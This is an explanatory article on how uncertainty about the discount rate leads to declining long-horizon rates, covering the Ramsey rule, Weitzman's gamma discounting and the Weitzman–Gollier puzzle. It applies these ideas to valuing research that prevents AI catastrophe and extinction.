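# Discounting Distant AI Catastrophe When the Discount Rate Is Uncertain

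## What discounting does to distant losses

Economists and governments use discounting to compare costs and benefits that fall at different dates. A future sum usually counts for less the further off it is. This matters for artificial intelligence because some of the losses that people fear from it, up to human extinction, may lie decades ahead, while the research that might prevent them costs money now. Whether that spending looks worthwhile depends heavily on the discount rate, and nobody knows the right rate. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this uncertainty is itself a reason to use lower rates for more distant dates.

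### Present value

The present value of a future benefit is the amount today that is worth as much as the benefit. The discount factor is the present value of one unit received at a given future date, and the discount rate is the yearly percentage at which this factor shrinks. At a constant rate r, the factor for a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + r)^t. To value a project, an analyst estimates the expected net benefit in each year, multiplies it by that year's factor and adds up the results. A prevented loss counts as a benefit, so the same method applies to preventing disasters.

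All rates here are real, meaning they apply to sums already adjusted for inflation. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance for officials who appraise public projects, warns that adding the inflation rate to the discount rate gives a wrong answer.

This is what £1 billion is worth today if it arrives after 20, 50 or 100 years:

| Years away | At 1% | At 3% | At 7% |
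|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £820 million | £554 million | £258 million |
| 50 | £608 million | £228 million | £34 million |
| 100 | £370 million | £52 million | £1.2 million |

Discounting a loss at 1% rather than 7% makes its present value about three times as large if the loss is 20 years away, and about 320 times as large if it is a century away. An agency that spends £52 million today to prevent a £1 billion loss in 100 years breaks even at 3%, but at 7% preventing that loss is worth only about £1.2 million today. US agencies are expected to use both rates under federal guidance from 2003, which is now back in force. Even an error of a tenth of a percentage point in a rate of around 3% changes the present value by about 2% at 20 years and about 9% at 100.

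### The Ramsey rule

The best-known way to build a discount rate goes back to a 1928 paper on saving by the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. In its usual form the Ramsey rule is

r = δ + μg

where δ is pure time preference (a discount on future welfare only because it is in the future), g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how fast an extra pound loses its value as people get richer.

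The Ramsey rule comes from comparing a small loss of consumption today with a small gain in t years. The loss lowers wellbeing in proportion to marginal utility, the wellbeing that one more pound brings, at today's standard of living. The gain raises wellbeing in proportion to marginal utility at the future standard of living, multiplied by e^(−δt) for the delay. If marginal utility is c^(−μ), where c is consumption per person, and consumption grows at rate g, then a pound in t years is worth e^(−δt) × e^(−μgt) of a pound today. Adding the exponents gives a discount rate of δ + μg, which is the Ramsey rule.

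HM Treasury currently sets pure time preference (δ) at 0.5%, μ at 1 and growth (g) at 2%. With μ at 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Fifty years of 2% growth make people about 2.7 times richer, so growth alone reduces the value of a pound in 50 years to about 37p. Pure time preference takes off a further 22%, which leaves about 29p. Most of the discounting in this example therefore comes from the expectation that our descendants will be richer than we are. Pure time preference has a smaller effect, but it still adds up over long periods. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study that the Treasury commissioned, points out that at 0.5% one hospital today has about the same value as two identical hospitals in 140 years.

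These values give a rate of 2.5%. The Treasury adds 1% for catastrophic and systemic risk, which brings the rate to 3.5% for the first 30 years. The added 1% has its own difficulties.

If growth is negative, the second term is negative too. People in a poorer future would gain more from an extra pound than we would, so the discount rate can fall below zero. A high μ therefore reduces the value of future benefits if people are richer then and increases it if they are poorer.

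The Ramsey rate applies to consumption, which analysts measure in money. Welfare needs a different rate, because a year of healthy life does not become less valuable when the person living it has a higher income. For effects on health and life, HM Treasury therefore drops the growth term μg and starts from 1.5%. In the official tables, a pound keeps about 20% of its value by year 50, and a year of healthy life keeps about 50%. Freeman and Groom prefer to convert health into money first, let its price rise with incomes, and discount the result at the ordinary rate. The two procedures agree if the price rises at μg. It is a mistake to value future lives at today's price and then discount them at the consumption rate, because this reduces their value to account for rising incomes, which do not make lives less valuable. For a catastrophe that kills people, this mistake could outweigh everything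 else in the calculation.

### Two places to look for a rate

The Ramsey rule yields a social time preference rate, which is derived from a view of social welfare. A social opportunity cost rate is based instead on the returns the money could earn elsewhere. The rationale is that a government that can earn 5% on another investment should not fund a project that returns 2%, since it could take the higher return and give the proceeds to the people the project was meant to help.

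The two approaches can give very different rates. In Freeman and Groom's table, New Zealand's guidance has an opportunity cost rate of 8% and a time preference rate of 2%. At constant rates, £1 billion 50 years from now would be worth £21 million today at 8% and £372 million at 2%. Part of such a gap reflects risk, because private investors demand a risk premium (extra return for benefits that arrive mainly in good times). The gap shrinks in a fair comparison, which sets a safe public project against a safe private asset of the same length. Freeman and Groom report that inflation-linked British government bonds with maturities from 10 to 40 years yielded between 1.7% and 2.2% in June 2026, not far from the 2.5% that the Ramsey rule gives before any addition for risk.

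A wide gap between the market rate and the government's discount rate also has awkward consequences. At a market return of 5%, a ten-year bond that pays £2 every six months and repays £100 at the end trades at £92.21. A government that discounts at 3.5% values the same payments at £104.45, so buying back its own debt would seem to create £12.24 of value per bond. Freeman and Groom, who give this example, conclude that market returns are informative even for someone who wants a time preference rate.

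That seems right for horizons at which markets exist. But Britain's inflation-linked yield curve stops at 40 years, and people not yet born do not trade the bonds. The case for time preference rests largely on those people. *The Social Rate of Time Preference and the Social Discount Rate*, a Mercatus Center paper, treats the choice of a rate as normative and recommends 3.5% for American projects within a generation. Of the 109 people who answered Freeman and Groom's survey question on the matter, 68% favored time preference for Britain and only 10% favored opportunity cost.

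### Spot and forward rates

Discount rates can differ by date, in which case "the rate for year 60" could mean either the spot rate or the forward rate. The spot rate is the average yearly rate from today to a given date. The forward rate applies only to one future year or period.

The Bank of England's *Yield curve terminology and concepts* gives a two-period example in which borrowing costs 6% a year for six months and 7% a year for twelve months. Someone who wants to borrow £100 for only the second half-year, at a rate fixed today, can borrow £97.09 for the whole year and lend it out for the first six months. They receive £100 at mid-year and owe £103.88 at the end of the year, so borrowing for the second half-year costs £3.88, or 7.77% at an annual rate. The 7% is the twelve-month spot rate, and the 7.77% is the forward rate for the second half-year, which raises the average from 6% to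 7%.

Official schedules, including the British one, list forward rates. The British rate drops from 3.5% to 3% after year 30, but the first 30 years are still discounted at 3.5%. The present value of £1 billion in year 60 is therefore £147 million, which corresponds to a spot rate of 3.25%. A reader who mistook the 3% for a spot rate would get £170 million. The same mistake would make £1 billion in year 31 worth £400 million today, more than the £356 million for £1 billion in year 30.

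### Why nobody knows the rate

Future growth and returns are unknown now but will eventually be observable, and past growth shows how widely they can vary. British consumption per person grew by about 2.9% a year from 1976 to 2000 and by about 0.8% a year from 2001 to 2025, according to Freeman and Groom. With the current British δ and μ, the Ramsey rule gives discount rates of 3.4% and 1.3% for these two growth rates. A benefit of £1 billion a century from now is worth £35 million today at the higher rate and £275 million at the lower. An analyst can assign probabilities to the possible rates and average the present values they produce. The certainty-equivalent discount rate is the single known rate that gives the same present value as this average. Under some important conditions, it falls as the horizon lengthens.

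We will not learn δ or μ in the same way by waiting, because they partly express what we owe to other people. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely for being later. The usual reply is that an impartial rule can require the present generation to save enormous amounts for descendants who will be richer anyway. There is more evidence on μ, though none of it measures quite the right thing. Estimates from British tax schedules are near 1.5, and a study of reported life satisfaction gives about 1.3. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 in place of the current 1. At 2% growth, raising μ from 1 to 1.5 adds one percentage point to the discount rate.

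Experts disagree about all of this, which is a separate problem from the uncertainty each of them admits to. In a survey of economists that Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the mean answer for δ was 1.1%, the median was 0.5% and the most common was zero. If one economist forecasts growth of 1% and another forecasts 2%, it makes sense to give each forecast some probability. But if one sets δ at zero because all generations count equally, and the other sets it at 1% because the living have a special claim on their own resources, neither accepts the average of 0.5%, and no future observation could test it. In a 2001 paper, Weitzman nonetheless treated a spread of expert opinion as if it were a probability distribution. Freeman and Groom say that averaging cannot remove ethical disagreement and that the Treasury must simply choose.

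### Two kinds of AI catastrophe

An AI disaster could cause a survivable collapse, which leaves people alive but much poorer, or extinction. The difference matters to discounting because the two outcomes push present values in opposite directions.

Suppose a collapse leaves consumption per person in 50 years at half of today's level. With μ at 1, a pound delivered to those people does twice the good that it does now, and after discounting for pure time preference at 0.5% a year, it is worth about £1.56 today. If humanity is extinct, the pound is worth nothing because no one is there to spend it. The chance of collapse therefore raises the value of anything that would still help the survivors, while the chance of extinction lowers the value of every ordinary project with late benefits. Work that prevents extinction is a separate case because its benefit is the whole future that would otherwise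 be missing.

The discounting rule also holds only for changes that are small relative to total consumption, and catastrophes are not small. When μ is 1, wellbeing is the natural logarithm of consumption, so halving consumption lowers wellbeing by 0.69 units. Valuing the lost half at the marginal utility of the intact world gives a loss of 0.5, while using the marginal utility of the collapsed world gives 1. Since neither is right, the analyst has to compare welfare in the two worlds directly. For extinction, the logarithm gives no finite answer, so the analyst needs a separate judgement about the worth of lives that never happen.

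Freeman and Groom briefly mention catastrophic AI among dangers to which people may be unable to assign meaningful probabilities, and without probabilities there is no expected benefit to discount. They add that people often use this excuse when the probabilities are merely hard to estimate.

Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Its benefits may come late because the systems able to cause a catastrophe may not exist yet, in which case a method developed now helps only once they do. The wait could also be short. At a discount rate of 3.5%, a benefit five years away keeps 84% of its value, and a percentage point either way changes little. But even someone who expects dangerous systems within five years has to decide how much the distant future is worth, because the benefit of preventing extinction is spread over every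 year that follows and much of it arrives late. If a constant yearly benefit begins next year and never ends, the share of its present value that arrives after year 50 equals the discount factor for year 50, which is 61% at a 1% rate, 23% at 3% and 3% at 7%.

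## How an uncertain rate becomes a falling rate

Suppose an analyst thinks the right discount rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal probability, and wants the present value of a benefit a century away. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that the analyst should average the discount factors rather than the rates. This means calculating the present value at each rate and averaging the results. Over a few years, the answer is close to what discounting at the average rate of 4% gives, but over a century it is about ten times as large. As the horizon lengthens, the certainty-equivalent discount rate (the single rate that gives the same present value) falls toward 1%.

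Weitzman was thinking mainly of the return on capital in the far future. People in 1898 could not have imagined computers or aeroplanes, and forecasters in 1998 faced the same difficulty. An unknown technology might make growth in the next century spectacular, or people might end up in a crowded, polluted world, disappointed by slow progress. Returns would be very different in these two worlds, and people have to decide on long-lived projects before knowing which will come.

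### Averaging discount factors

The formulas are simpler if interest compounds continuously, so that the discount factor at a constant rate r is e^(−rt) instead of 1/(1 + r)^t. At low rates this changes the numbers only slightly. At 1%, £1 billion in 100 years is worth £368 million today rather than £370 million.

For a benefit t years away, each possible rate has its own discount factor, e^(−rt). Multiplying each factor by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected discount factor, which economists write as E[e^(−rt)]. The certainty-equivalent discount rate R(t) therefore satisfies

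e^(−R(t)t) = E[e^(−rt)]

Taking logarithms and dividing by −t gives

R(t) = −(1/t) ln E[e^(−rt)]

The certainty-equivalent rate is a spot rate, and it is lower than the average of the possible rates because a fall in the rate adds more to present value than an equal rise takes away. At 4%, £1 billion in 100 years is worth £18 million today. At 1%, it is worth £368 million, which is £350 million more. At 7%, it is worth £0.9 million, which is about £17 million less, and no higher rate could remove more than the original £18 million.

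On a graph, the discount factor drops steeply as the rate rises from zero and then flattens out. Mathematicians call a curve of this shape convex. Jensen's inequality is the theorem that the average of a convex function's values is greater than its value at the average. Here it gives

E[e^(−rt)] > e^(−E[r]t)

whenever r is uncertain, so R(t) must be below E[r], the average rate. The curve bends more sharply at longer horizons, which is why the gap grows.

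Weitzman assumed that the project is small relative to the world economy and that its payoff is uncorrelated with the true rate. The choice to average present values is open to challenge, because averaging future values instead gives a rate that rises with the horizon, as the economist Christian Gollier pointed out.

### The example in full

With rates of 1% and 7% equally likely and lasting for ever, £1 billion has these present values:

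| Years away | If the rate is 1% | If the rate is 7% | Average of the two | At a known 4% | Spot rate | Forward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £990 million | £932 million | £961 million | £961 million | 3.96% | 3.91% |
| 10 | £905 million | £497 million | £701 million | £670 million | 3.56% | 3.13% |
| 50 | £607 million | £30 million | £318 million | £135 million | 2.29% | 1.28% |
| 100 | £368 million | £0.9 million | £184 million | £18 million | 1.69% | 1.01% |
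| 200 | £135 million | under £1,000 | £68 million | £0.3 million | 1.35% | 1.00% |

The spot rate for year 100 is the natural logarithm of the average factor, 0.1844, divided by −100. The logarithm is −1.691, so the rate is 1.69%. Of the £184 million, 99.8% comes from the 1% case. The 7% case is just as probable but adds almost nothing, because discounting at 7% for a century removes nearly all of the value.

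*Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues) uses the same pair of rates and finds a spot rate of 1.17% in year 400. *Discounting the distant future* (Newell and Pizer, 2003) uses the pair to value $1,000 in 200 years. The present value is 34 cents at the average rate and $68, or 200 times as much, when the discount factors are averaged.

How far the rate falls depends heavily on the spread of possible rates. If they are 3% and 5%, the mean is still 4%, but Freeman and Groom (2014) calculate in *Positively gamma discounting* that the spot rate falls only to 3.6% after 100 years and 3.2% after 400.

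The forward rate falls faster than the spot rate and is the right one for comparing two distant dates. Weitzman was uneasy that ordinary discounting makes a cataclysm in four centuries count for so much less than the same cataclysm in three. At a constant 4%, the extra century reduces its weight by a factor of 55. In the two-rate example, the factor is only 2.7, because by then the forward rate is almost exactly 1%.

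Both cataclysms may still have small present values, especially if rates are predictable for a while, because the discount rate starts to fall only when the uncertainty begins. Suppose everyone knows that the rate will be 4% for the next 30 years and then become either 1% or 7% permanently. A benefit of £1 billion in year 130 is then worth £56 million today. If the uncertainty began at once, it would be worth £136 million. Weitzman made the same point with a "near future" in which the rate is known and a "distant future" in which it is not.

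### Why the limit is the lowest rate

There is a short proof for constant rates. Call the lowest possible rate r_min and its probability p. The expected discount factor is at most e^(−r_min t), because no possible rate gives a larger factor. It is at least p × e^(−r_min t), because that is what the lowest rate contributes by itself. Converting both limits into rates gives

r_min ≤ R(t) ≤ r_min + ln(1/p)/t

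The last term shrinks towards zero as t grows, so R(t) falls towards r_min. In the example, p is one half and ln 2 is 0.69, so R(100) is at most 1.69%, and the true value is just below that.

Weitzman's own proof concerns the forward rate and also covers rates that vary over time, provided each eventually converges. The forward rate is a weighted average of the possible rates, and the weight on each is its share of the expected present value. The ratio of the 7% case's weight to the 1% case's weight is e^(−0.06t), which tends to zero as t grows. When the possible rates are constant, the forward rate falls at a speed equal to their variance, calculated with the same weights. In the example, it initially falls by 0.09 percentage points a year, and the decline slows as the 7% case loses weight.

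The probability p affects how quickly the rate falls but not where it ends up. Suppose the 1% rate has one chance in a hundred and the 7% rate has the other ninety-nine. At 100 years, the 1% case supplies 80% of the expected present value, although the spot rate is still 5.4%. By year 500 the spot rate is 1.9%. At very long horizons, the discount rate depends mostly on the lowest rate the analyst considers possible, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that. Weitzman required only that no rate be negative in the long run. He allowed the lowest rate to be zero, in which case each additional year in the far future adds almost no discounting.

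He also concluded that the best policy under uncertainty will look more like the best policy for a low-rate world than like one based on the average rate, because the low-rate case has the most weight in any long-term calculation.

### Gamma discounting

To build a practical schedule of discount rates, an analyst needs a probability for each possible rate. In 2001 Weitzman got these by emailing economists with doctorates to ask what real interest rate they would use for projects to counter climate change. The 2,160 replies ranged from −3% to 27%. *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2014) gives their mean as 4% and their standard deviation as 3%. Weitzman gave every reply equal weight and averaged the discount factors.

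The replies closely fitted a gamma distribution, a single hump with a long tail to the right and nothing below zero. This shape happens to make the averaging easy. A gamma distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its expected discount factor is (β/(β + t))^α. The rate at which this factor shrinks, which is the forward rate, is α/(β + t). If m is the mean of the distribution and s its standard deviation, then α = m²/s² and β = m/s², and the forward rate becomes

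F(t) = m / (1 + s²t/m)

The forward rate starts at the mean and falls towards zero. It halves after m/s² years, which is 44 years for a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3%. These values give the following schedule:

| Years away | Forward rate | Spot rate | Present value of £1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.27% | 3.61% | £697 million |
| 50 | 1.88% | 2.68% | £262 million |
| 100 | 1.23% | 2.10% | £123 million |
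| 200 | 0.73% | 1.52% | £48 million |
| 400 | 0.40% | 1.02% | £17 million |

Weitzman simplified the falling rate into steps, with forward rates of 4% for the first five years, 3% up to year 25, 2% up to year 75, 1% up to year 300 and zero after that.

The schedule is somewhat sensitive to how the curve is fitted. In their 2014 paper, Freeman and Groom refitted it to the positive replies and got a spot rate of 2.41% at 100 years, which makes the £1 billion worth £90 million rather than £123 million. Leaving out the few negative replies matters much more. With equal weights, a single reply of −3% among 2,160 would by itself make £1 billion in 300 years worth £3.75 billion today, and the figure would keep growing with the horizon. The gamma curve avoids this by assuming that rates below zero are impossible. There is a separate dispute about whether expert opinions should be pooled like this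 at all.

*Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2009) adds that an extra pound is worth more in a world with poor returns, because people there consume less. It therefore weights each possible return by the marginal utility of consumption that goes with it. Weitzman's main example has a mean return of 6%, a standard deviation of 3%, no pure time preference and a μ of 3 in the Ramsey rule. At a known 6%, a pound in 100 years is worth about a quarter of a penny today. Ordinary gamma discounting raises this to 2.6p, and the marginal-utility weights raise it to 40p, even though the chance of a return below 1% is only about 1 in 200. In the model, the return changes overnight and then stays the same for ever. Weitzman called this very extreme and did not expect such strong results from a more realistic model.

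### From economists to the public

Economists can apply the same averaging to ordinary people's preferences. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) uses survey answers from 79,273 people in 76 countries to estimate each person's pure time preference and μ. It puts these estimates into the Ramsey rule and calculates the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne.

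For someone with average preferences, the social cost of carbon is $5.4 per tonne. When Dong and colleagues calculated it for each person and averaged the results, they got $30.5, or 5.6 times as much. Under other assumptions about growth, damages and preferences, the multiple ranged from 2.7 to 195. The highest figure comes from a damage estimate in which warming brings benefits at first and harm later, so impatient people count mostly the benefits while patient people count the harm.

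The public was less patient than Weitzman's economists, with an average discount rate of about 7.1% against 3.9%. Views also varied widely, and people with a low δ tended to have a low μ too. This puts more people at both extremes than there would be if δ and μ were unrelated. A gamma formula that treats the two as independent gives a social cost of $13.2, less than half the figure from the actual answers.

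A patient minority accounts for much of the $30.5 average. The median person's figure is $7, so a majority vote would set the social cost of carbon close to the value implied by average preferences. One weakness in the data is that the survey asked about small gambles and private choices over about a year. Dong and colleagues rescaled the answers to match Drupp and colleagues' survey of economists, which was about public policy. They assume that people who are impatient with their own money are also impatient on behalf of society, which they say they cannot test.

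### Why the rate has to persist

In the two-rate example, the true rate is unknown but never changes. The decline in the discount rate depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose instead that a fresh coin toss sets the rate at 1% or 7% every year. Over a century, the high and low years largely cancel out, and the average rate is very likely to be near 4%. The expected discount factor for one year is 0.9612. Because the tosses are independent, the factor for t years is 0.9612 to the power t, which is ordinary discounting at a constant 3.96%.

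Between these two cases, the result depends on how long each rate lasts before the next toss:

| How long each rate lasts | Present value of £1 billion in 100 years | Spot rate for year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £19 million | 3.96% |
| 25 years | £51 million | 2.97% |
| 50 years | £101 million | 2.29% |
| For ever | £184 million | 1.69% |

The mean and the spread are the same in every row. Only persistence differs, and it changes the answer almost tenfold.

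Variance gives another way to see this. The discount factor for year t depends on the sum of all the yearly rates up to then. If that sum is roughly normally distributed, with mean mt and variance V, the expected discount factor is e^(−mt + V/2), so

R(t) = m − V/(2t)

In their review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom compare the two extremes. If the yearly rates are independent and each has variance s², the variances add, so V = s²t and R(t) = m − s²/2 at every horizon. If the rates are perfectly correlated, the sum is t times a single draw, so V = s²t² and R(t) = m − s²t/2, which keeps falling as t grows.

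With a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3%, independent rates give a certainty-equivalent rate of 3.96%, as the coin tosses did. A permanent rate gives 3.55% at ten years, very close to the exact 3.56%. At 100 years the formula for a permanent rate gives −0.5%, which is impossible when the true rate is either 1% or 7%. This happens because the formula uses a normal distribution, which has no lowest value, so the certainty-equivalent rate can fall without limit.

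Real interest rates probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Newell and Pizer model them as an uncertain long-run mean plus deviations that fade over time. Each year's deviation is a fraction ρ of the previous year's, plus a new random shock. Uncertainty about the long-run mean is permanent, so it lowers the forward rate by a further fixed amount each year, without limit. The deviations lower it by at most the variance of the yearly shocks divided by 2(1 − ρ)². This maximum is 100 times as large when ρ is 0.9 as when it is zero, and 10,000 times as large when ρ is 0.99. Estimates of ρ come from historical data, and when ρ is near 1, a small error in the estimate changes the maximum greatly.

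Weitzman anticipated part of this. He wrote that if interest rates return to their mean extremely slowly, his result holds for centuries but fails over millennia. He also credited the economist Andrew Metrick with observing that a tendency to return to the mean does not remove persistence if nobody knows the mean.

Arrow and colleagues describe a model of economic growth by Gollier, with no pure time preference and a μ of 2, in which average growth is permanently either 1% or 3%. Growth also varies independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 3.6%. This yearly variation is much larger than the uncertainty about the average, but it lowers the discount rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point at every horizon. Uncertainty about average growth makes the rate fall from 3.8% today to 2% after 300 years.

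### If the discounter is hyperbolic

A rate that falls because of uncertainty is different from a rate that falls because people prefer it that way. Newell and Pizer give the example of someone who discounts at 5% for the next 100 years and not at all after that. In 2000, this person would give up $1 in 2150 to gain $2 in 2200. By 2100, both dates are within the next 100 years, and the person would rather have the $1, although nothing has changed except the date. In Weitzman's argument, people may also reverse a decision later, but only because they have learned what the rate is.

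Psychologists often describe people's falling discount rates with the hyperbolic discount factor 1/(1 + ht), where h measures impatience. Uncertainty alone can produce the same curve. If the rate has a gamma distribution with α = 1, the expected discount factor is 1/(1 + ht) with h = 1/β. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, notes that researchers in biology and psychology have derived hyperbolic discounting by averaging over uncertain hazards, where a hazard is the chance per unit of time of losing a reward while waiting for it. The longer a reward has survived, the more likely it is that the hazard was low all along, so further waiting seems less risky.

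Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, studied a discounter who is already hyperbolic but does not know the right h. Weitzman's theorem still holds, but it is not much help, because the yearly rate implied by any hyperbolic curve eventually falls to zero. They looked instead for the single h that would give the same expected discount factor at each date. This certainty-equivalent h also falls as the horizon lengthens, but its limit is the probability-weighted harmonic mean of the possible values, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. For equally likely values of 1%, 2% and 3%, the limit is about 1.64%, which is below the ordinary mean of 2% but well above the minimum of 1%.

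This happens because hyperbolic factors shrink much more slowly than exponential ones. When t is very large, 1/(1 + ht) is close to 1/(ht), so the ratio between two factors approaches a constant rather than zero. If h is 1% or 7% with equal probability, the equivalent single value of h approaches 1.75%, and the 7% case still contributes at least an eighth of the present value however distant the benefit is.

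## Objections to averaging present values

Weitzman's falling rate depends on averaging present values. Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy*, averaged future values instead. With the same beliefs about interest rates, his method gives a discount rate that rises with the horizon towards the highest possible rate. Economists call the conflict the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle, although Pazner and Razin described it in 1975.

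### Averaging future values

Gollier compared a project with the alternative of leaving its cost in the capital market until the project pays off. At a constant rate r, £1 in the market grows to e^(rt) after t years. If r is uncertain, the expected amount is E[e^(rt)], and a project that returns less than this per pound does worse than the market on average. The matching discount rate is

(1/t) ln E[e^(rt)]

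If the rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal probability, £1 grows over a century to either £2.72 or £1,097. The average is £550, which is what £1 would become at a steady 6.31%. Here are the two methods side by side:

| Years away | Rate from present values | £1 billion is worth | Rate from future values | £1 billion is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.56% | £701 million | 4.44% | £641 million |
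| 50 | 2.29% | £318 million | 5.71% | £58 million |
| 100 | 1.69% | £184 million | 6.31% | £1.8 million |
| 200 | 1.35% | £68 million | 6.65% | about £1,700 |

Averaging present values and averaging future values give nearly the same answer at ten years, but at 100 years the answers differ by a factor of 100. At that horizon, nearly all of the average present value comes from the 1% case, while nearly all of the average future value comes from the 7% case.

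Gollier gives the example of a project that earns a certain 1% a year for 200 years, while the market earns either 0% or 5% a year with equal probability. A dollar in the project becomes about $7. A dollar in the market either stays a dollar or becomes about $17,000, so the market looks far better on average. But the present value of the project's $7 is $7 if the market earns 0% and close to zero if it earns 5%. The average present value is more than $3.50 for a $1 outlay, so anyone who averages present values should take the project.

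### Who bears the risk

Under the future-value rule, the present generation sets aside a fixed sum and its descendants receive whatever it grows to. To offset a loss of £1 billion in 100 years, the present generation would set aside £1.8 million. This grows to about £2 billion at 7% and about £5 million at 1%. The average is £1 billion, but if the rate is 1%, the people who suffer the loss receive only enough to cover half a percent of it.

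The present-value rule puts the risk on the present generation. In effect, that generation promises £1 billion whatever happens, then sets aside enough to keep the promise once it learns the rate. It must set aside £368 million at 1% and £0.9 million at 7%, so the expected cost is £184 million.

Gollier wrote of Weitzman and himself, "I believe that we are both wrong." Neither economist's rule started from what people want, and a third rule, ranking projects by their expected rate of return, would give a constant discount rate. Hepburn and Groom showed in 2007 that the discount rate depends on the date at which the analyst values costs and benefits, but their framework gave no reason to prefer one date to another.

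### Two attempts at a resolution

Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, added the missing preferences. In this model, a planner learns the return on capital and then chooses how much society consumes and saves. Under the best available plan, an extra pound of consumption today adds as much to welfare as e^(rt) extra pounds in year t, because otherwise the planner could do better by saving more or less. Moving a small project's costs and benefits between dates at the market rate therefore leaves welfare unchanged. The valuation date then does not matter, provided the analyst weights each possible outcome by the marginal utility of consumption in that outcome.

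Gollier now concluded that both rules were right once corrected in this way, and that if the return is permanent, the corrected rate falls with the horizon towards the lowest possible return. Weitzman's uncorrected formula is exact when utility is logarithmic (μ = 1), but gives too high a rate if μ is above 1 and too low if μ is below 1. If returns are independent from year to year rather than permanent, with mean m and standard deviation s, the rate is m + (½ − μ)s² at every horizon. For a mean of 4%, a standard deviation of 3% and μ = 1, that is 3.96%, the same as in the yearly coin tosses.

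Gollier had resolved the puzzle by making the planner averse to risk. Mark Freeman, who later co-wrote the Treasury's 2026 review, thought that this changed the question, because the original puzzle was about a risk-neutral planner. His *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (2009) keeps the planner risk-neutral but assumes a preference for smooth consumption over time. In this model, interest rates are high when people expect to be much richer later. A fund therefore pays out most when an extra pound does least good, and averaging future values leaves this out. The expected change in welfare is proportional to the expected present value, so Weitzman's rule is right and Gollier's can lead a planner to reject projects that raise welfare.

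Freeman's proof uses a project whose cost lies between the values the two rules give it. In the two-rate example, the project would cost £18 million and prevent a £1 billion loss in 100 years. Its expected present value is £184 million, ten times the cost. But £18 million invested in the market would have an expected value of £10 billion after 100 years, so someone using the future-value rule would turn the project down.

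Freeman also imagined two investors who hold the same government bills, one of whom knows less about the interest rate. The less informed investor calculates a higher expected future value, although both portfolios will end up worth the same. This argument is a less convincing reason to choose between the rules, since ignorance also raises the expected present value. Freeman answered that uncertainty does affect what a future payment is worth today, whereas a portfolio's final size depends only on the returns it actually earns.

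### The step that settles it

Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, then gave a short joint proof, which *Economics Letters* published in 2010. Let p_i be the probability that the true rate is r_i. If it is, let M_i(0) be the welfare from an extra pound of consumption now and M_i(t) the welfare from an extra pound in year t, with any pure time preference included. A project that costs k pounds now and pays £1 in year t raises expected welfare if

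Σ p_i M_i(t) > k Σ p_i M_i(0)

When the planner optimises, M_i(0) = e^(r_i t) M_i(t) for every possible rate. Using this to eliminate M_i(t) gives

k < Σ p_i M_i(0) e^(−r_i t) / Σ p_i M_i(0)

which is an average of discount factors, weighted by probability and by marginal utility today. Eliminating M_i(0) instead gives

1/k > Σ p_i M_i(t) e^(r_i t) / Σ p_i M_i(t)

which is an average of future values, weighted by probability and by marginal utility in year t. Both lines restate the same condition, so they allow the same maximum cost and imply the same discount rate.

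The two-rate example shows how large the correction is. With logarithmic utility, people consume the same amount today whichever rate is true, so the present-value weights stay at one half each and £1 billion in 100 years is worth £184 million today. By year 100, people are 403 times richer in the 7% case than in the 1% case, so an extra pound is worth 403 times less to them. This puts 99.75% of the future-value weight on the 1% case. The weighted average of what £1 grows to drops from £550 to £5.42, and dividing £1 billion by 5.42 gives the same present value of £184 million.

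The corrected rate looks like Weitzman's rather than Gollier's because the weights on present values are the same for every horizon. The weights on future values shift towards the low-rate case as the horizon lengthens, which cancels the growing influence of the high rate.

The proof assumes that society adjusts its consumption optimally as soon as it learns the rate, and that capital earns the same return however much of it there is. It also assumes that the uncertainty comes from a single permanent shock, which people learn about just after they decide on the project, and that the project is small and its payoff certain. The first assumption matters most. If society saves too little by the planner's own standard, a pound invested for the future is worth more than a pound consumed now, so the equality between M_i(0) and e^(r_i t) M_i(t) fails and the two averages can differ again.

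### Risk-adjusted gamma discounting

When μ is above 1, consumption today does depend on the rate. In Weitzman's risk-adjusted version of gamma discounting, there is no pure time preference and people consume a fraction (μ − 1)/μ of the return on their capital. If the return is 1% rather than 7%, the present generation consumes a seventh as much, because it has to save for descendants who will also be poor. With μ = 3, an extra pound today is 343 times as valuable in the 1% case as in the 7% case. In the two-rate example, £1 billion in 100 years would be worth £367 million, and the discount rate would start at 1.02%, already close to its minimum of 1%.

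Weitzman worked this out for a gamma distribution of returns with mean m and standard deviation s. The discount factor is

(1 + s²t/m)^(μ − m²/s²)

Setting μ to zero in the exponent gives ordinary gamma discounting. In Weitzman's main example (m = 6%, s = 3% and μ = 3), the exponent is −1 and the factor is 1/(1 + 0.015t). The spot rate is about 1% at 50 years, 0.9% at 100 and 0.3% at 1,000.

Very unlikely outcomes produce these low rates. Returns below 0.5% have a probability of about 1 in 2,500 and average about 0.4%. At 0.4%, people consume one fifteenth of what they would at 6%, so an extra pound is worth 15³, or 3,375, times as much to them. That more than offsets the low probability. Adjusting the probabilities for this difference in value gives returns below 1% about half of the total weight. Weitzman called this a "fear factor".

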